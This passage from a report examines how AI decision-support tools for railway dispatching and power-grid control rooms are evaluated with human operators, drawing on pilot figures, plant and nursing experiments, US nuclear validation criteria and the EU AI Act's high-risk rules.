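Pitane Blue (2023) reported that an AI dispatching tool, apparently the same one, avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in a year on the Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich S-Bahn (urban rail) networks, or about 159 minutes a day. Munich's central S-Bahn line alone carries about 900 trains a day, so the average saving across the three networks is less than 11 seconds per train. Ordinary day-to-day variation can easily hide an effect this small, so the figure depends heavily on the estimate of delay without the tool,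 which the news report doesn't explain.

None of the published figures clearly compares operation with a tool and without it:

| Figure | What it compares | With and without the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% better performance | The optimiser with and without learned hints | No, a standalone result |
| 70% of advice followed | The trains' order and the advised order | No |
| 100 seconds gained | Trains in the advised order and trains in another order | No |
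| 58,000 minutes avoided | Actual delay and an unexplained estimate | Unclear |

The more recent publications describe new pilot lines and expansion plans. No comparison of delay with and without ADA-PMB appears to be public yet.

### What shadow mode can show

In shadow mode, a tool runs on live data but dispatchers don't see its advice, so they work as they did before. Developers can check how often the solver meets its 90% target on real traffic, whether the advice appears early enough to use, whether it changes from one minute to the next, and how often following it would send a train onto a closed track.

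Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if dispatchers had followed the advice. Once they let train 1234 go first, the next snapshot reflects their decision and the tool has to plan from there, so its own plan for the following 20 minutes is never carried out. It also can't show whether dispatchers would read the advice, catch its errors or have time to telephone the signal setter.

It can, however, supply a baseline for agreement. Suppose trains run in the advised order 62% of the time while the advice is hidden and 70% of the time once dispatchers can see it. The tool has increased agreement by only eight percentage points, so most of the apparent acceptance would have occurred without it.

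### Staggering the rollout

Comparing delays before and after a tool arrives is risky because timetables, weather and building work change too. A staggered rollout partly addresses this by starting the tool in different areas at different times. Zieger and Richta list six pilot areas, with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day. A trial could start all six in shadow mode, then switch one area, chosen by lot, to visible advice every two months. The areas still waiting would show how traffic was changing without visible advice.

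For one area that has the tool and one that is still waiting, the estimate is

Effect = (change in delay with the tool) − (change in delay without it)

Suppose average delay rises from 150 to 160 seconds per train in the first area after the tool starts, while building work across the network raises it from 150 to 185 seconds in the waiting area. The estimated effect of the tool is then 10 − 35 = −25 seconds per train, an improvement, although the first area's figures alone would suggest that the tool had failed.

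The method works only if both areas would have changed by about the same amount without the tool. That is doubtful for a network of similar S-Bahn trains and a line that mixes freight with fast passenger trains, so each area should also be compared with its own past. Distant areas are better for comparison, because avoiding delay in one area can also reduce delay in a neighbouring one. This could happen with the Frankfurt–Hanau and Kinzig valley pilots, which meet at Hanau.

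DB InfraGO's actual pilots started at different times between October 2020 and May 2025, so the company could analyse its existing records in this way. However, it didn't choose the order at random. It began with the Berlin S-Bahn, where trains run at similar speeds and dispatching is relatively simple.

The coming expansion is a better opportunity to measure the tool's effect. The task force calls for at least ten pilot lines in 2026 and a wider rollout in stages from early 2027, and DB InfraGO could draw lots to decide which of the technically ready lines get the tool first. Simply comparing 2026 with 2028 would mix up the tool's effect with those of the task force's other measures. One of these is a digital replacement for the orders that staff now mostly dictate to drivers by telephone during faults. It is due to become compulsory by December 2026, and in DB InfraGO's tests it roughly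 halved trains' waiting time in such cases. Because it is meant to arrive across the network at about the same time, a staggered rollout of ADA-PMB could largely separate the two effects. The task force also wants more dispatchers on particular lines. If they start work on a line in the same month as the tool, even a staggered rollout can't separate their effect from the tool's.

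## Methods from other workplaces: a simulated chemical plant and nurses given misleading predictions

DB InfraGO's published figures do not show what dispatchers do when ADA-PMB's advice is wrong, and the GridOptions evaluation did not test this either. Two experiments from other workplaces used methods that grid and railway researchers could adopt. Engineers in Turin separated the effect of an AI adviser from the effects of better alarms and better instructions. Researchers at Ohio State University measured how much worse nurses' judgements became when an AI tool gave misleading predictions.

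### A formaldehyde plant with four kinds of support

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Its control room has three screens and 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, plus some doctoral students and professors. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. Group 1 had paper procedures and a list of alarms all in white. Group 2 had the same procedures, but colours showed each alarm's priority. Group 3 read the procedures on screen, and Group 4 also had an AI adviser.

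Each group differs from the one before it in a single feature, so researchers can tell which feature had an effect. If a grid company introduced a new alarm display and an AI tool together, it might credit the AI with an improvement that came from the display. But researchers can't tell from this design whether the adviser would help people who have only paper procedures.

After 30 to 45 minutes of training, the participants worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each:

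1. The automatic pressure control in the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
2. The nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A temperature controller fails and the manual control doesn't work either. While alarms multiply, the participant has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until a field worker repairs the fault.

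Everyone did the scenarios in this order, so poorer results in the third may reflect tiredness as well as difficulty.

The researchers measured workload with NASA-TLX and situation awareness in two ways. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate their understanding of the situation (U), the demands it makes on their attention (D) and the attention they have available (S). The score is U − (D − S). In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions while the simulation keeps running. Participants said which alarm they would check first, why an alarm had gone off and what their action would change, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. SPAM would suit a grid or railway trial because it doesn't pause the simulation, although some participants found the questions intrusive when they were busy.

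The researchers measured performance using the simulator's logs, which show how soon participants first acted, how long they took to clear the alarm and what state the plant ended up in. The overall grade is less useful for judging safety. The fastest quarter of recoveries count as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and the rest as "poor", so about half would be graded poor even if everyone had kept the plant safe.

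### How the AI adviser works

The adviser has two parts. The first is a dynamic influence diagram, a model that experts build from their knowledge of how faults, measurements and actions affect one another. It estimates how likely each fault is and recommends the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = sum over all faults h of P(h | e) × U(a, h)

Here P(h | e) is the probability of fault h given the evidence e, and U(a, h) is the value of taking action a if h is the true fault. Suppose the tank pressure is dropping, and the diagram gives an 80% chance that the pressure controller has failed and a 20% chance that the sensor is wrong. Taking manual control is worth 100 in the first case and 40 in the second, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. Waiting is worth 0 and 90 respectively, for an expected utility of 18, so the adviser recommends manual control. The diagram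 is "dynamic" because it repeats this structure over several time steps, with each state depending on the one before.

The diagram recommends a range, such as opening a valve to between 40% and 50%. The adviser's second part, a reinforcement learning agent trained in the simulator to bring the process back to its target, supplies an exact value. Each type of fault has its own agent, and the diagram activates the one that matches its diagnosis. As a safeguard, the adviser displays the agent's value only if it falls inside the diagram's range. If the agent proposed 57%, for example, the participant would see only the range.

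This check can catch a stray value from the agent but not a wrong diagnosis. If the diagram identifies the wrong fault, it also activates the wrong agent, and the two may agree on a harmful setting.

### What the plant experiments found

The table shows each group's mean ratings of the support it received in scenarios 1, 2 and 3. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 7 in another.

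| Group | Support | Help with alarm priorities | Help from procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White alarms, paper | 2.81 / 2.67 / 2.19 | 4.14 / 4.05 / 3.62 |
| 2 | Coloured alarms, paper | 4.38 / 4.33 / 4.14 | 4.33 / 4.57 / 3.48 |
| 3 | Coloured alarms, screen | 4.27 / 4.40 / 3.68 | 4.23 / 4.15 / 3.32 |
| 4 | Coloured alarms, screen and AI | 4.43 / 4.18 / 3.62 | 4.26 / 3.98 / 3.10 |

Colouring the alarms by priority, which a control room could do without any AI, made the clearest difference. Group 1 rated alarm priorities significantly lower than the other groups did in every scenario. A follow-up paper by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, adds that this group reacted more slowly and opened more screens than necessary. Some of its members tried the wrong procedure first because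 they could not tell which alarm mattered most.

The ratings for procedures are harder to interpret. In scenario 2, Group 2 rated its procedures significantly higher than Groups 1 and 4 did, but the researchers made at least 27 comparisons, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Also, some people in Group 4 followed the adviser instead of the procedures, so they had less reason to rate the procedures highly.

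The table shows only what participants thought of their support. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared the performance of 47 participants. All of them had procedures on screen, and about half also had the adviser. Those with the adviser acted sooner, cleared alarms faster, kept closer to the prescribed settings and reported less workload. But outcomes for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The comparison gives no p-values for the individual measures, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

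The adviser helped less in the third scenario, which had more alarms. The group using it became less accurate and its workload rose. Keeping the reactor cool required constant, abrupt changes. The agent could make these instantly in a standalone test, but a person at a control panel could not. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the agent needs to account for human reaction time. Grid and railway developers could test for the same problem by adding a realistic delay before each recommended action takes effect.

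The results for situation awareness conflict. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that awareness rose with the adviser, but in their group comparison, scores on both SART and SPAM were lower with it. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, also warn that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the adviser. The lower SPAM scores are hard to interpret because the AI group's questions were about the adviser's suggestion, and the first could come as early as the second minute instead of around the sixth. In a control-room trial, both groups should answer the same questions about the grid or the trains at the same point in the scenario.

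Bodily signals gave weak evidence that the adviser reduced mental load. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (2025), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues found that pupils were smaller in the group with the adviser (p = 0.003), which they interpret as a lower mental load. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. The pupil analysis treats about 90 measurements from 41 people as independent, which makes the p-value too small. Pupils also shrink when people look at something bright, and the group with the adviser spent more time looking at a different part of the screen, so brightness could explain some of the difference.

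The simulator's logs may be more useful than the smartwatches. Abbas and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of observations, to records of the process, the alarms and the participants' actions. They report that the model predicted failure in the third scenario with 95.8% accuracy, often well beforehand. They did not describe a test on new participants, for whom the accuracy could be much lower. Grid and railway simulators record similar data, and researchers could test such a model on crews whose data were not used to fit it.

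### No run with wrong advice

None of the papers on the plant describes a run in which the adviser was deliberately wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated the adviser's values as "ideally optimal" and measured how far participants departed from them. An operator who rightly refused bad advice would therefore be marked as making an error.

Most of the errors Amazu and colleagues observed were failures to use good advice. Several participants did not notice a suggestion at first, and others skipped steps. When the AI adviser seemed to contradict the on-screen procedures, participants stopped using it. One person meant to close a window but pressed the emergency shutdown button, because both buttons were blue. Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until the operator asks for them, but they did not test this.

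The plant experiments show how to separate the effect of an AI tool from the effects of the rest of the control room. Researchers need to vary the quality of the tool's advice to find out what happens when the tool fails.

### Joint activity testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and colleagues at Ohio State University have been developing a method for testing human-AI teams since 2020. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes the method as measuring how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. Researchers select cases that range from easy to very hard, and from ones the AI handles well to ones where it fails badly. People work through the cases with and without the AI, and the researchers plot the team's performance across the range.

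The shape of the plot matters more than its average. If performance declines gradually, the team can still cope when the case is harder or the AI is worse. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Ohio State University's description of the method for industry, calls a team brittle if its performance drops suddenly. The plot can also help researchers anticipate cases they did not test. If performance is falling steeply at the hardest case in the trial, a harder one on the real network is a reason for concern. But this is extrapolation, and a few points can't establish where the next drop will come.

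### Nurses given right and misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and their colleague David Woods published their largest experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

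Everyone could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI's output took four forms:

- no AI output
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted the relevant data
- the prediction and the annotations together

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

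A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers compared changes in concern with how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart without AI. Suppose that, without AI, participants rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of 4 points. If the percentages are shifts relative to that gap, a 100% loss lowers concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 3, the same as for a patient in no danger.

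Participants had handled some of these cases easily without AI, but judged them wrongly when the prediction was misleading. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have missed this problem, and might have led evaluators to expect a strong team because the two struggled with different cases.

The annotations did not protect participants from misleading predictions, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo attributes this to the prediction's solid red bar, which overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Showing evidence beside a recommendation may therefore not prevent over-reliance in control rooms either. The follow-up analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. The researchers do not think participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the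 AI.

An average would have made the tool look helpful. The midpoints of the published ranges are a gain of 60% for the best kind of prediction and a loss of 108% for the worst. If nine predictions in ten were of the best kind and one was of the worst, the average effect would be 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or a gain of about 43%.

The experiment measured judgements about fixed cases. Participants did not treat a patient, see the patient get worse or have a colleague who could object. A grid operator who accepts bad advice may notice a rising flow two minutes later and reverse the action. Researchers who apply the method to a control room should therefore let the simulation continue after the mistake and measure how well operators recover.

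### A grid trial with nine combinations

Suppose a grid company tests a tool that recommends switching actions. Researchers prepare problems at three levels of difficulty. An easy problem has one overloaded line and a familiar remedy. In a medium problem, maintenance rules out the usual remedy. In a hard problem, two lines are overloaded and one measurement is out of date.

They also prepare three kinds of advice. Right advice removes the overload and leaves the grid N-1 secure. Incomplete advice removes the overload but omits a step, so the grid cannot survive another failure. Wrong advice moves the overload to another line. The invented results below show the percentage of runs in which crews made the grid N-1 secure within 30 minutes.

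| Difficulty | Without the tool | Right advice | Incomplete advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94 | 99 | 95 | 92 |
| Medium | 80 | 95 | 82 | 70 |
| Hard | 60 | 90 | 55 | 15 |

To calculate an average for normal service, the company needs to know how often each combination occurs. Suppose 70% of problems are easy, 25% medium and 5% hard. The tool gives right advice on 97% of easy problems, 90% of medium ones and 70% of hard ones. It gives wrong advice on 1%, 3% and 15% respectively, and incomplete advice on the rest.

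With this weighting, crews succeed 96.2% of the time with the tool and 88.8% without it. On hard problems alone, the average is still higher with the tool, at 73.5% against 60%. But when the tool gives wrong advice on a hard problem, crews succeed only 15% of the time, compared with 60% without the tool.

That combination makes up 75 of every 10,000 problems. Crews would leave the grid insecure in about 64 of the 75 with the tool and in 30 without it. The tool prevents hundreds of other failures, but more than doubles failures in the situations where a second overload is most likely to start a cascade. A single average of 58% for *d* in the team-accuracy formula would hide the 15%.

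The company can also use the table to decide whether to switch the tool off for hard problems. If it could recognise them in advance, doing so would lower overall success only slightly, to 95.5%, and would prevent the extra failures that wrong advice causes on them. The company would also lose the benefit of right advice on those problems, so it might prefer to redesign the display and test again. AI Frontiers warns against just patching each error that a trial finds. No trial covers every situation, and a patch can introduce new faults, so the researchers want tests to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody foresaw.

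A railway version could start with two late trains, increase to five, and then add a blocked junction. Correct advice would give the best order of trains, incomplete advice would leave out a passenger connection, and wrong advice would send a train towards a closed track. At DB InfraGO, the trial should include both the dispatcher and the signal setter and record which of them caught the error. If signal setters catch most of the errors, automating the link between the two roles would remove an important check.

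### How to run a wrong-advice trial

Before planting an error taken from a standalone test, researchers should ask an experienced operator whether anyone could detect it from the information in the control room. An undetectable error tests only recovery, while one that contradicts a reading on the next screen also tests whether people check. Researchers should include both kinds in the trial and report the results separately.

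The wrong recommendation has to look like any other. If the tool normally shows a confidence score, the planted error needs a realistic one, because an unusually low score would give it away. The people who play field crews and neighbouring control rooms should not know which runs contain errors, because their voices might reveal it.

Researchers should define difficulty before the trial, for example as the number of actions in the shortest remedy. If they labelled problems as hard after seeing which ones crews failed, the table would show scores falling with difficulty however the crews had performed. They should also give different crews different kinds of advice on each problem. Otherwise, a low score for wrong advice might come from one unusually awkward problem.

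The log of each run should record when the advice appeared, when someone first questioned it, when the crew stopped following it, and when the network was secure again. A crew that accepts bad advice but repairs the damage in three minutes is safer than one that doubts the advice immediately but argues about it for twenty minutes.

Afterwards, the researchers need to tell participants which wrong recommendations they planted. Operators who go back to work believing the real tool made those errors may start rejecting its good advice.

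### Students, planted errors and participants who expect them

Most of the people in both experiments were students, who may be easier to mislead than experienced staff. Morey and colleagues accounted for clinical experience in their analysis and argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. However, only 12 of their 462 participants were licensed nurses, too few to give a precise result for professionals. The flight-simulator experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence about professionals, since six of its eight professional pilots followed a flawed recommendation without considering the traffic. Experience therefore doesn't guarantee protection, but the size of the nurses' loss is a poor guide to how grid operators would perform, so a grid company that borrows the method has to measure its own crews.

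Another objection is that operators see far more wrong advice in a trial than in service. In the grid example, a crew that worked through all nine combinations once would receive flawed advice in six of the nine runs. Joint activity testing partly addresses this by reporting each combination separately. Researchers can include as many errors as they need and then weight the results by how often each combination occurs in service, as in the calculation above.

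That reply works only if people catch errors equally often whether errors are common or rare. They probably don't, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment put in less effort when they had a better tool. Adding runs with correct advice helps by making errors rarer, but a crew that met all six flawed combinations would need 60 runs for only one in ten to be flawed. At half an hour each, those runs would take 30 hours. It is more practical to give each crew nine runs with correct advice and one with flawed advice, and to spread the six flawed combinations across crews.

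Researchers could also vary how often the tool makes errors. Suppose crews catch 60% of errors when three runs in ten contain one, and 40% when only one in ten does. If the real tool is wrong once in 50 problems, the company should expect its operators to catch fewer than 40% of its errors.

Participants may also learn to expect planted errors, especially after they find the first. To limit this, researchers can place the flawed run at random, withhold feedback until the end, and analyse each crew's first encounter with an error separately. Any remaining suspicion will mostly make crews look better than they would in normal work, so a bad result is stronger evidence against the tool than a good result is in its favour.

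Suspicion can also distort the results in the other direction. Crews that have just caught an error may reject correct advice in the next run, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Comparing how often crews accept correct advice before and after the first error would show whether this happens.

Testing during regular training could avoid much of the problem. Operators already have simulator sessions, and with their agreement a company could occasionally plant an error in the tool's advice, months after the tool has become routine. They would know that the advice is sometimes wrong but not when, just as they do at work.

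## What regulators require to be tested with people: nuclear control rooms and the EU AI Act

Regulators differ on whether a company must test an AI tool with its operators. In the United States, the nuclear regulator expects crews to work through normal operation and emergencies in a realistic simulator before it accepts a new control-room design. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test high-risk AI systems and to design them so that people can oversee them, but it does not expressly require a test with operators. The Act has different rules for electricity and railways.

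### Integrated system validation

*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the criteria that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use to review control-room designs. The NRC's page for the document listed no later revision in April 2025.

The main test with people is integrated system validation. Crews do their normal work in a simulator, and evaluators check whether the equipment, software, procedures and people can run the plant safely together. Before this test, the company seeking approval checks that the displays and controls provide what each task needs and follow design guidelines.

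The criteria also cover changes to existing control rooms. The NRC expects a validation if a change may alter operators' tasks, make them more demanding, or affect displays and procedures in ways that could worsen performance. An AI tool that recommends actions would probably meet at least one of these conditions. A minor change that should have little or no effect on workload and errors may not need validation.

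Applicants who ask the NRC to approve their method in advance have to submit the detailed scenarios, measures and pass marks. The NRC does not accept a plan to develop them later. Its staff may watch the trials.

### How applicants choose scenarios

No crew could work through every situation a plant might face, so the applicant selects a sample that varies in three ways:

- **Plant conditions** include startup and shutdown, failures of instruments and screens, and accidents such as a broken steam pipe.
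- **Tasks** include the actions that matter most for risk, monitoring automatic systems, following procedures, and solving problems that the procedures don't fully cover.
- **Difficult circumstances** include heavy workload, a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period, and fatigue on night shifts.

The NRC's example of a problem that the procedures don't cover is a leaking steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would reveal the leak have failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. A comparable grid scenario would be the overload that Koster observed in the Netherlands, which was caused by output that a power plant had not declared.

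Applicants should not fill the sample with scenarios that they expect crews to pass, that are easy to set up, or that resemble textbook accidents. The GridOptions evaluation, which included no emergencies or poor advice, would not meet this standard.

The sample should also include situations designed to cause human error, so that evaluators can see whether crews recover. A trial in which an AI tool gives wrong advice would fit this description, although the criteria don't include one. The display failures they list are losses of function, such as an alarm screen that stops working. An applicant who tested an AI tool only by switching it off would not learn how crews handle wrong advice, which is more dangerous than a blank screen because operators may not notice it.

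### Who takes part and in what simulator

Test crews should resemble the people who will work in the control room, such as licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers. The NRC advises against using members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews known to perform well. Several of the grid and railway trials would not meet these conditions. The ACAT trial used a research engineer, the second GridOptions round used hand-picked operators, and the Dutch crew study used drivers from earlier trials. These choices were reasonable for early research but would be a weakness in a final safety test.

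The applicant also has to consider the smallest, normal and largest shift crews. This would matter for an AI tool if a company later used the tool to justify smaller crews, because three operators may have time to check its advice when two would not.

Participants should receive much the same training as plant staff, but they should not practise the test scenarios. Training should continue until their performance stops improving from one trial to the next. Each crew should face a similar range of scenarios, in an order that varies between crews. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because random assignment evens out differences only when there are many crews.

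The simulator should reproduce the whole interface, including displays that the scenario does not require, because these extra displays can affect how people use the others. Noise and lighting should be realistic, and data should arrive with the same delays as in the plant. People playing field workers follow scripts. The evaluators may work for the applicant but must never have been on the design team.

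Even a careful test can influence how participants behave. The NRC lists four ways this can happen: participants may want a particular result, try to please the evaluators, guess how results should differ between conditions, or try harder because someone is watching. It refers to *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) for more detail.

### Pass marks and what follows a failure

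Before the test, the applicant labels each measure as pass/fail or diagnostic. Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is acceptable, and diagnostic measures help explain why crews performed as they did. The measures cover the state of the plant, the operators' tasks, the work of finding and arranging displays, situation awareness, workload and physical factors such as whether operators can reach the controls. Each measure needs a criterion, which can be set on one of four bases. The grid examples below are illustrations.

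| Basis | What evaluators compare performance with | Possible grid criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A limit from engineering analysis | The grid is N-1 secure again within 30 minutes |
| Benchmark | One existing system considered acceptable | Crews solve at least as many problems as they do without the tool |
| Norm | Many earlier systems | Response times match those in several other control rooms |
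| Expert judgement | A standard set by specialists | Experienced operators would accept the crew's plan |

A requirement is the best basis for a safety claim, since matching a benchmark does not make a team safe.

The NRC also wants a margin, because performance may vary more in real operation than in the test. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes and four crews take 21, 24, 26 and 29 minutes. All four pass, but the slowest has only a minute to spare, and another crew could easily take longer in real operation.

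Different measures of the same thing should agree, and if they don't, evaluators should find out why. This check would have been useful in ACAT's OLIVE scenario, where the participant's self-rating did not match the state of the grid.

If crews miss a criterion, the evaluators record a "human engineering discrepancy". The applicant should resolve any discrepancy from a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. The applicant also needs to correct other discrepancies that could affect safety, unless it can justify leaving them. After each correction, the applicant checks that it works and has not caused new problems, generally by repeating the kind of test that found the discrepancy.

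ACAT's use of bus numbers shows how this could work for an AI tool. Suppose crews missed a deadline because they had to translate the numbers into substation names. The developers would change the labels, look for the same fault on other displays and test the tool with crews again. They would also consider smaller faults together, because an unclear label, a slow screen and an extra telephone call might each delay crews by only a minute or two but combine to use up the time available.

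### Weaknesses of the nuclear approach

*Development of a Tool Kit for Integrated System Validation* says the criteria are so general that analysts are often confused about how to apply them. It also calls the process tedious and labour-intensive, and proposes software for the repetitive steps. The general wording gives applicants considerable freedom, since they propose their own pass marks and the criteria set no minimum number of crews. Much therefore depends on how closely NRC staff examine the proposal.

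Another weakness is that validation comes late, after the applicant has fixed the significant problems found in earlier checks. By then the design is nearly finished and changes are expensive. NUREG-0711 also recommends testing throughout the design process, but it counts these earlier tests as design work. Early testing was valuable in the Dutch study of automatic trains because controllers rejected the traffic management system while its developers could still add conflict detection.

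Frequent updates make an AI tool harder to validate than a control panel that stays the same for years. TenneT's developers planned to update GridOptions' shortlist about once a month, and a full validation each time would be impractical. But an update that looks minor on screen can introduce new kinds of error. After each update, a network company could repeat a few trials in which the tool gives wrong advice, and run a full validation only when operators' tasks or the kinds of errors the tool makes have changed.

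### What the AI Act requires developers to test

The AI Act sets testing and oversight rules for high-risk AI systems. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires testing before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. They may include testing in real-world conditions, but the article doesn't mention tests with operators.

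Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A developer could set a target of correct advice in at least 95% of simulated overloads and meet it by testing the AI without operators. That test would measure how often the advice is right (*a* in the formula for team accuracy), but not how often operators catch wrong advice (*d*).

There is a good argument that the Act nevertheless implies a test with people. The tests must cover Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A developer can check without operators that a stop button works, but not whether operators would notice wrong advice. Article 9 also requires developers to consider foreseeable misuse and the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of users. However, a developer could argue that Article 14 concerns the system's design, so inspecting the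 interface is enough. The wording does not clearly rule out either reading.

European standards could settle the question by specifying a test with operators. Developers who follow a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request to support EU law, are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. But these standards are late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives their delay as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

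### How the Act deals with automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely.

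Knowing a tool's limits does little to keep people from over-relying on it. Zhang and colleagues told their pilots about the tool's limits, yet most of those given only recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A warning in a manual or a training course might therefore meet Article 14's wording without helping operators catch more errors. Researchers could test this by comparing crews with and without the warning in trials where the tool gives wrong advice.

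Being able to override advice also helps only if operators have time to find a better action. A trial could test whether they still have enough time when the tool gives wrong advice shortly before the deadline for a decision. Another could shut down the tool partway through an emergency to test whether operators can carry on without it. NUREG-0711 already calls for plant staff to train in switching smoothly to backup systems.

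Article 14 allows developers to build oversight measures into the system or to identify measures, such as training, for the company using it to carry out. A supplier that sells a tool to a network company must test it, but the network company has the operators and often the simulator. A purchase contract could require both companies to take part in a team test and state who pays for it.

### Which electricity tools are high-risk?

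Annex III of the Act lists the uses that can make an AI system high-risk. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, these include use as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The reason, according to Recital 55 as reproduced by DATUREX, is that a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life.

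Whether a grid tool is high-risk therefore depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". Under the definition as amended in July 2026, a tool is a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The definition excludes tools used only for non-safety aspects of, for example, user assistance, efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

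The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples to accompany its draft guidelines:

| Electricity tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Warns the control centre of an expected outage | Not high-risk |
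| Forecasts grid imbalances, although errors could affect grid stability | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts electricity demand | Not high-risk |

The first two examples are hard to tell apart. The Commission reasons that the second tool only adds to the information the operator uses to decide, but the same seems true of the first. GridOptions could be classified either way, because it supports decisions about how power flows through the grid but leaves the choice to the operator.

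The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also doubtful. It argues that a false warning does not cause an outage and that the tool is only one of several precautions, but it overlooks missed warnings, such as those in FirstEnergy's control room in 2003. The part on regulated products in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts missed detections and loss of function as failures. By that reasoning, a warning tool could be a safety component if operators had come to depend on it. Researchers could test for this dependence by making the tool fail silently in a simulator and measuring how long crews take to notice the problem.

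The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft rules as a "narrow gateway" into the high-risk category for critical infrastructure. A developer can also conclude that a listed system is exempt because it poses no significant risk. The developer must document this assessment before the system goes on sale or into use, and authorities can ask to see it.

It is unclear whether GridOptions and ADA-PMB count as AI under the Act, since both rely mainly on optimisation. The July amendment lists technology codes for the organisations that assess AI systems, and one code covers AI systems based on search and optimisation. The Act therefore does not automatically exclude optimisation software, but the code does not establish that either tool is covered.

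### Why the rules for railways differ

Annex III does not list railways. Some railway equipment instead comes under Annex I, which lists EU product laws, including the directive on rail interoperability. That directive is in Section B of the annex, and very little of the AI Act applies directly to products covered by Section B. Articles 9, 14 and 15 are among the provisions that do not apply directly. Railway law continues to govern these products, and the EU is to add corresponding AI requirements to it "in due course".

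Article 106 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain further rules under the rail directive (DATUREX, *Art. 106 AI Act*). This gives the Commission more freedom than a direct duty would. The article sets no deadline, but for machinery the July amendment requires matching rules to apply by August 2028.

Even the future railway rules might not cover a dispatching assistant. A railway AI system is high-risk only if it is a product under the listed law, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. The draft guidelines do not count minor service degradation or inconvenience as danger, and because of interlocking, wrong advice from ADA-PMB would normally cause only delays. Software that drives a train or controls signals is more likely to count as high-risk.

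The split between the sectors can lead to the same tool being classified differently, which is odd. The Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include a tool that translates between a transport control centre and its drivers, because it contributes to the safety of public transport. Since Annex III doesn't list railways, the same tool in a railway control room would apparently not be high-risk.

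The July amendment makes it easier to test high-risk railway products in service. Under the new Article 60a, member states may allow developers to test them in real-world conditions to check whether they meet the Act's requirements. The member state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the developer must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. The tests could include staff and measure how often they catch errors, but Article 60a doesn't require this.

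### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The July amendment set these new dates:

| Date | Systems covered | Effect in control rooms |
|---|---|---|
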